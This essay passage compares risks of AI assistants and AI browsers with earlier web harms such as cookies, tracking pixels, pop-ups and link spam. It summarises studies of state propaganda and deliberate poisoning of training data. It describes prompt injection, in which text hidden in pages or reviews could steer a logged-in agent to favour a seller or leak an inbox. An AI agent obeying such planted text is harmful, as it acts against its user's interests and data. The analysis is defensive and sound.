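Assistants cite official state media far more often than the covert Pravda network. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, a study from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, collected 18,263 answers from four assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. They found that 34.6% of answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of these citations. Most of the rest were to open Russian state media and institutions, which the assistants rarely identified as such.

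The citations did not increase before the election, so the researchers think they reflect how assistants choose sources in Russian rather than a campaign to influence the vote. Data voids explain the obscure false claims quite well, but they can't explain why these sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. The answers were generally factual, so the harm is mainly that they present a state broadcaster as an ordinary news source.

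Part of the reason may be commercial. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, points out that leading newspapers in democratic countries usually charge for access or block AI companies' crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free to read. Newspapers have good reason to do this, since assistants that summarise their reporting may lose them readers. But these restrictions mean less competition for governments that want to give their material away.

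Blocking known sites does not necessarily keep their claims out of AI answers. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). Other sites may have carried the same claims. For example, Wikipedia contributors have repeatedly cited Pravda sites, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*.

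Propaganda can also reach a model through its training data. In a 2026 Nature paper, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in one large public training collection matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They then trained an open model further on such material. After only 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese. Commercial models also described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, though this could have other causes.

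The Chinese material was written for human readers, so it shows that state control of the media can influence models without anyone targeting them. People may also be able to plant text deliberately. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that text outsiders add to other people's web pages could end up in about 0.13% of the documents in a typical training collection. In the paper's experiments, the effect was smaller in larger models and after further training, which is mildly encouraging for the much larger commercial models.

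### What an AI browser sees and does

A biased answer can mislead a user, but they still decide what to do. An AI browser, a browser with a built-in assistant, can act by itself. Perplexity released Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas that October, at first only for Mac computers.

An ordinary assistant that searches the web gets the public version of a page. An AI browser works with the page on the user's screen. If cookies keep the user logged in to their email, bank and shops, the assistant can read an inbox or an order history when the user asks for help with it. Both products can also act as agents, opening tabs, clicking buttons and filling in forms. A shop's server receives these requests with the user's cookies attached, so it can't easily tell them from the user's own.

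Browsers have long had a rule that keeps sites apart, so a script on a recipe page can't read the email that the user has open in another tab. That rule applies to programs but not to sentences in English. An AI browser's assistant reads both the recipe page and the email, and it can carry text from one to the other because the user has asked it to help with both.

The danger is prompt injection, in which a model treats text on a page as a request from the user. The EchoLeak attack exploited this weakness. Microsoft's February report warns that outsiders can hide such instructions in web pages, emails and documents. Spammers in the 1990s also hid words on their pages, but search engines only counted those words, while an AI assistant might follow them as instructions.

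The sentence could come from someone other than the site's owner, for example in a product review or a comment under a news story. In normal use, an AI browser also meets all three of Willison's conditions for such an attack.

AI companies have been fairly frank about the difficulty of preventing prompt injection. When Atlas came out, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, called it an unsolved problem. In December 2025 OpenAI compared it to scams and wrote that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Perplexity wrote in October 2025 that the problem required rethinking security from the ground up. Microsoft's February 2026 report lists several layers of protection in its assistants but describes them as still evolving.

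The companies have therefore also tried to limit the damage from a successful attack. At launch, Atlas's agent could not download files, install extensions or use other programs on the computer. On some sensitive sites, such as banks, it stopped unless the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out of their accounts, which removes most of the danger but also much of the usefulness, because the agent then can't do tasks such as reordering groceries.

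Asking the user to approve important steps is close to what Tony Sanders suggested in 1993, after VanHeyningen's page had made people's browsers send email without their knowledge. Approval works if the requests are rare enough for people to read them. If an agent asks every few minutes, many users will presumably click "yes" without reading, as they do with cookie banners.

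## What the cases share, where they differ, and how far they predict

The guess that people will click "yes" to an AI browser's requests is based on how they responded to cookie banners. How far to trust such comparisons depends partly on how much the web's own cases had in common. The cookie row in the table below covers only third-party cookies, since hardly anyone objects to cookies that remember what is in a shopping basket.

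| Feature | Arrival | Who named the harm first | Who changed a default | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images inside the page | 1993 | VanHeyningen, August 1993 (forged requests) | No major browser maker | Browsers still fetch images without asking |
| Third-party cookies | 1994 | Holtman, February 1996 | Apple, March 2020; Mozilla, in stages | Chrome allows them, Safari blocks them, Firefox keeps them in separate jars |
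| Tracking pixels | By 1998 | A poster to the cypherpunks list, February 1998; Smith in detail, 1999 | Gmail, by loading images itself; Apple Mail from 2021, after asking the user | Common in email and on websites, where scripts now do much of the work |
| Pop-ups | Between 1995 and 1998 | Users, who could see them | Microsoft, August 2004 | Unrequested windows are rare, overlays are common |
| Ranking by links | 1998 | Its inventors, who thought the risk small | Search companies and a blog firm, January 2005 (links in comments) | Google still fights spam, with a milder policy in Europe |

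### Early warnings, late changes

Someone usually identified the harm early. VanHeyningen wrote six months after Andreessen proposed the IMG tag, and Holtman wrote about seventeen months after Netscape released its first test browser. Both inferred the harm from how the technology worked, without waiting for someone to be harmed.

Ranking by links was different because its inventors saw a weakness and dismissed it. *The Quest for Correct Information on the Web* had proposed using links to counter "search engine persuasion", the practice of writing pages to fool engines that counted words. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) then predicted that scores personalised to a chosen starting page would be "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests". At worst, it said, companies might buy links on important sites, but this seemed under control because it cost money. However, companies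 will pay for a link if the extra visitors are worth more than its price.

An early warning didn't lead to an early fix. Seven years passed before Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) introduced the "nofollow" label for links in comments. Microsoft, Yahoo and the blog software company Six Apart backed it, according to *Search Engines, Bloggers Team to Fight Spam* (Hicks, 2005). Of the five cases, third-party cookies had the clearest warning and the longest wait for a fix. Safari became the first mainstream browser to block them all by default 24 years after Holtman's warning. In *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More*, WebKit expected Chrome to follow by 2022.

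Change usually came from a company altering what its software did for everyone. In late 2003, nearly half of people online at home could get a free pop-up blocker from their internet provider, but only a small percentage used one, an analyst told InternetNews. Microsoft's first test version of its own blocker, released that December, was off unless the user turned it on, and the usual view was that pop-ups would survive it. ClickZ's *Default is "On" for Pending IE Pop-up Blocker* reported that Microsoft then changed the default to on. The main exception is European consent law, which did not change browsers.

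When one harmful practice was restricted, the harm also tended to move to another. After Safari limited how long cookies set by scripts could last, tracking scripts began keeping their identifying numbers in another part of the browser's storage, which had no expiry date. WebKit's developers responded by having Safari delete everything a site's scripts had stored once the user had gone seven days of Safari use without interacting with that site. Pop-ups turned into overlays, and some spammers took over sites that already had a reputation. This is a reason to expect only partial success from any single rule, though partial success can be worth having, as Firefox's was with cookies.

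### Why pop-ups went and third-party cookies stayed

Advertisers gave up pop-ups with little resistance because they had little to lose. Pop-ups made up 7.4% of the online advertisements shown in the third quarter of 2003, more than double the share a year earlier. Yet one agency told InternetNews that they accounted for well under a tenth of its media spending, and another put its share at perhaps 5%. Pop-ups also lost their effect over time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Software emerges to block 'popup' ads* reports that advertisements for the X10 video camera brought 28 million visitors to its maker's site in the first five months of 2001, but that visits dropped off quickly as people tired of the advertisements.

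Tracking was worth far more. In 2021 Apple started requiring apps to ask before tracking people. According to Nieman Lab, this requirement, though far short of a ban, cost social media platforms nearly $10 billion. A company facing losses of that size has good reason to defend a default.

The people who argued over the default were mostly not the people it affected. When Google kept third-party cookies in Chrome, *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* (Chavez, 2025) cited "divergent perspectives" among the publishers, developers, regulators and advertising industry Google had consulted. Users appear mainly as people free to change the setting. In October 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) stressed marketers' and publishers' requests for better measurement of advertising.

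Pop-ups differed from cookies in that users could see them, advertisers could replace them, and browsers could recognise them by a simple rule. The two cases alone can't show which of these differences mattered most, so they don't establish that companies fix the harms users can see and leave the rest. Safari offers a little evidence that the browser maker's income matters more than visibility. Tracking was just as invisible to Apple's customers as to Google's, and Apple blocked it anyway.

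The current browser defaults listed in MDN's *Third-party cookies* roughly fit this. Brave, Safari and Firefox restrict tracking cookies, whereas Chrome blocks third-party cookies by default only in its private mode. Microsoft, like Google, sells advertising, but its Edge browser blocks trackers from sites the user has not visited. Advertising income therefore seems to make a strict default less likely, but it doesn't determine the default.

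### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem of timing. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can predict its effects, but hard to change by the time those effects are plain. By then it has become "part of the whole economics and social fabric", a phrase quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the later difficulty to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

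The cookie closely fits Collingridge's account of late control, because advertising networks already depended on it by the time the standard appeared. Legitimate uses grew too. MDN describes a company whose shop, forum and returns service have separate addresses and share a sign-in box from a fourth. That box relies on a third-party cookie, so a browser that blocks such cookies can log customers out. Browsers now include exceptions in their code for popular sites that would otherwise break.

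The account of early ignorance fits much less well, because Holtman foresaw the harm. Still, when people asked Kristol in the late 1990s whether he knew of any actual privacy violation, he had to say no. He later added that he wouldn't have expected a company doing such things to admit it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, give Collingridge's fuller wording, that too little is known early on "to warrant controlling" the technology. This describes the cookie case better than the popular version, in which nobody sees the harm coming. The engineers could explain the harm but not yet show that it had happened, while advertisers could point to income they would lose at once.

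So better forecasting would not have helped much. The burden of proof mattered more, and in practice it fell on the people who wanted the default off. After the DoubleClick affair provided an actual case, the Clinton administration banned cookies from federal websites in June 2000 unless there was a compelling need. It could do so easily because it controlled those sites.

Collingridge didn't regard the dilemma as hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also stresses. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised keeping alternatives available and choosing options with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. For a default, this favours "off". A browser maker that ships a feature turned off can turn it on later without breaking anyone's business, but turning off a feature that shipped on is much harder. The drawback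 is that some useful services may never appear, because too few people switch the feature on. Collingridge accepted a similar trade, in which a flexible technology gives up some of the savings from scale.

Genus and Stirling also criticise him for not explaining how to identify the affected people in advance. The cookie standard ran into this problem with both the advertising networks, which it caught by surprise, and ordinary readers, who were never likely to join a mailing list about HTTP headers.

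*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) argues that AI makes the timing worse because generative AI has spread through workplaces and institutions faster than personal computers or the commercial internet did, so systems may become entrenched before anyone has examined them properly. This is convincing for habits and income, but the software itself is easier to correct than a 1990s browser, which each user had to replace. For example, ChatGPT and Grok removed trackers from their websites while researchers were still studying them.

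There may also be ways to learn about harms sooner. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) proposes making records of the material that goes into AI models open to inspection while developers can still modify or retrain them. The paper claims only that this would narrow the dilemma, which seems right. A record of what an assistant has read and sent could do the same for privacy, because outsiders would need less time to find evidence for a suspicion.

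### The case against judging AI by the web

The five web features were chosen because they led to harm, so they can't show how likely a new feature is to cause harm. Browsers gained many other features in the same years, such as tables, that caused no lasting trouble. If browsers gained fifty notable features and only these five caused lasting trouble, a new feature picked at random would have a one in ten chance of doing the same. Fifty is an invented number, and estimating the real likelihood would require an actual count.

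Some of the alarms were also wrong or badly inflated, including Senator Grassley's claim about pornography and the fear that pictures would swamp networks. Early press stories often described cookies as something an intruder had planted on the reader's hard drive, but a browser stores only cookies sent by servers it has contacted. VanHeyningen was right about the mechanism, but the lasting problem was tracking, not forged threats.

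The benefits matter too. Advertising paid for services that many people could not have afforded, and Google, even with spam in its results, was much better than the engines it replaced. A critic who compares each feature with a perfect version of it, rather than with what people would have used instead, will condemn nearly all of them.

These are good reasons to distrust a bare analogy, such as "cookies went wrong, so assistant memory will". They are weaker reasons to distrust a warning that explains, step by step, how the harm would happen. Holtman and Smith each described which server would receive what, and anyone could check their reasoning at the time. The only thing to check in Grassley's claim was the number, which was wrong. A few examples can't prove that warnings about mechanisms are generally reliable, but it makes sense that they would be, since other engineers can find any mistakes.

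A deeper objection is that AI assistants can do things no web page could:

- **The advertisement can be part of the answer.** Browsers could block a separate window, and search engines could label a separate listing. When a model writes a sponsor's case into its own advice, there may be nothing separate to block or label. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label made little difference while the chatbot kept on persuading.
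- **One company may hold both the memory and the advertising business.** Google came close in 2016 with DoubleClick's records, but those had to come from other companies' sites, whereas people tell an assistant about their lives directly.
- **Answers vary from one user to the next.** Smith could point to a tag on Quicken's home page, and any reader could look at the source and find it. Researchers who audited ChatGPT's advertising had to imitate users on a large scale, and the company can still reply that its real users see something different.
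- **The user can ask the model for protection.** Nobody could talk a 1996 browser out of sending a cookie. In the flight-booking tests by Maier and colleagues, one sentence from the user was enough to stop most recommendations of the sponsored flight.

The last difference is an improvement over the web. An AI company could also make the assistant ignore sponsors unless the user says otherwise, which would raise another dispute over a default setting.

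The web's record is therefore a good guide where AI products reuse the web's mechanisms. Answers that load images, chat pages that carry tracking scripts and content written to win citations have developed much as the older cases suggest. The record is a poor guide to persuasion in conversation, for which experiments on the models themselves are much better evidence.

### Six questions for a new interface

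The older cases do suggest what to ask of a product before it has harmed anyone.

| Question | Web case behind it |
|---|---|
| What does it send without the user asking, and to whom? | Images, pixels |
| What does it remember, and can the user erase that without the company's help? | Cookies |
| Who pays, and can their payment change what the user sees? | Pop-ups, paid listings |
| What happens if the user changes nothing, and how hard would that be to reverse in five years? | Third-party cookies |
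| Can the user see the harm, and if not, can an outsider measure it? | Pixels, pop-ups |
| Who would gain by feeding it loaded material? | Link farms |

Take an AI browser whose user types "find me cheaper car insurance". The assistant might work like this:

```
1  Opens the user's email and reads last year's policy
2  Opens a comparison site; reads prices, advertisements and reviews
3  Fills in a form with name, date of birth, address and claims
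4  Recommends an insurer, or buys the policy
```

An ordinary browser would contact the email service and the comparison site too, but with the assistant, the text of both also goes to the AI company if its model runs on its own servers, as the large ones do. A user who asks for help with insurance may not realise that this sends the AI company a copy of the old policy. If the assistant's memory is on, it may keep the renewal date and details of the car and last year's accident, and clearing the browser's cookies won't remove them.

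Comparison sites commonly earn commission from insurers, so the order of the quotes may already reflect those commissions. The company behind the browser may also sell advertising, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. A careful buyer would want to know whether pages the assistant reads in the browser can influence the advertisements it shows later. Asking the assistant to ignore sponsors and compare total prices may help with the quotes, but it can't change what the company does with data from those pages.

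The most important default is whether the agent starts out logged in to the user's accounts. On this point, AI browsers are in much the same position as third-party cookies were in early 1996. Engineers understand the danger, and the companies have described prompt injection as unsolved. Few insurers or shops are likely to depend on logged-in agents yet, so a strict default would cause little disruption now and probably much more in five years. A sensible default would keep the agent logged out and have it ask for access to each account when a task needs it. In this example, the agent would ask only once, for access to the user's email.

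The user can watch the agent click but can't see why it preferred one insurer. The reason might be a sentence hidden in a customer review. Outsiders can test this more easily than they can test ChatGPT's advertising, because a researcher can build a page, plant a sentence in it and see what the agent does. A log of every page the agent read and every form it sent would help researchers and users, and it shouldn't be difficult to provide.

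An AI browser does worst with the material it loads. A spammer who fooled a search engine in 2004 gained a visit, and the visitor could still leave. Someone who fools an agent that is logged in to an email account and allowed to buy things might gain a sale or the contents of the inbox. Until the companies have a dependable defence, the agent should stop before it pays or sends personal details, even though that makes it slower.

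These answers will soon be out of date. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought that scrutiny should continue after a technology is established. AI companies also revise their products far more often than the companies he wrote about did. OpenAI repeatedly revised its rules on health and finance advertising during 2026, so anyone who asked about payment in the spring would have needed to ask again by the autumn.
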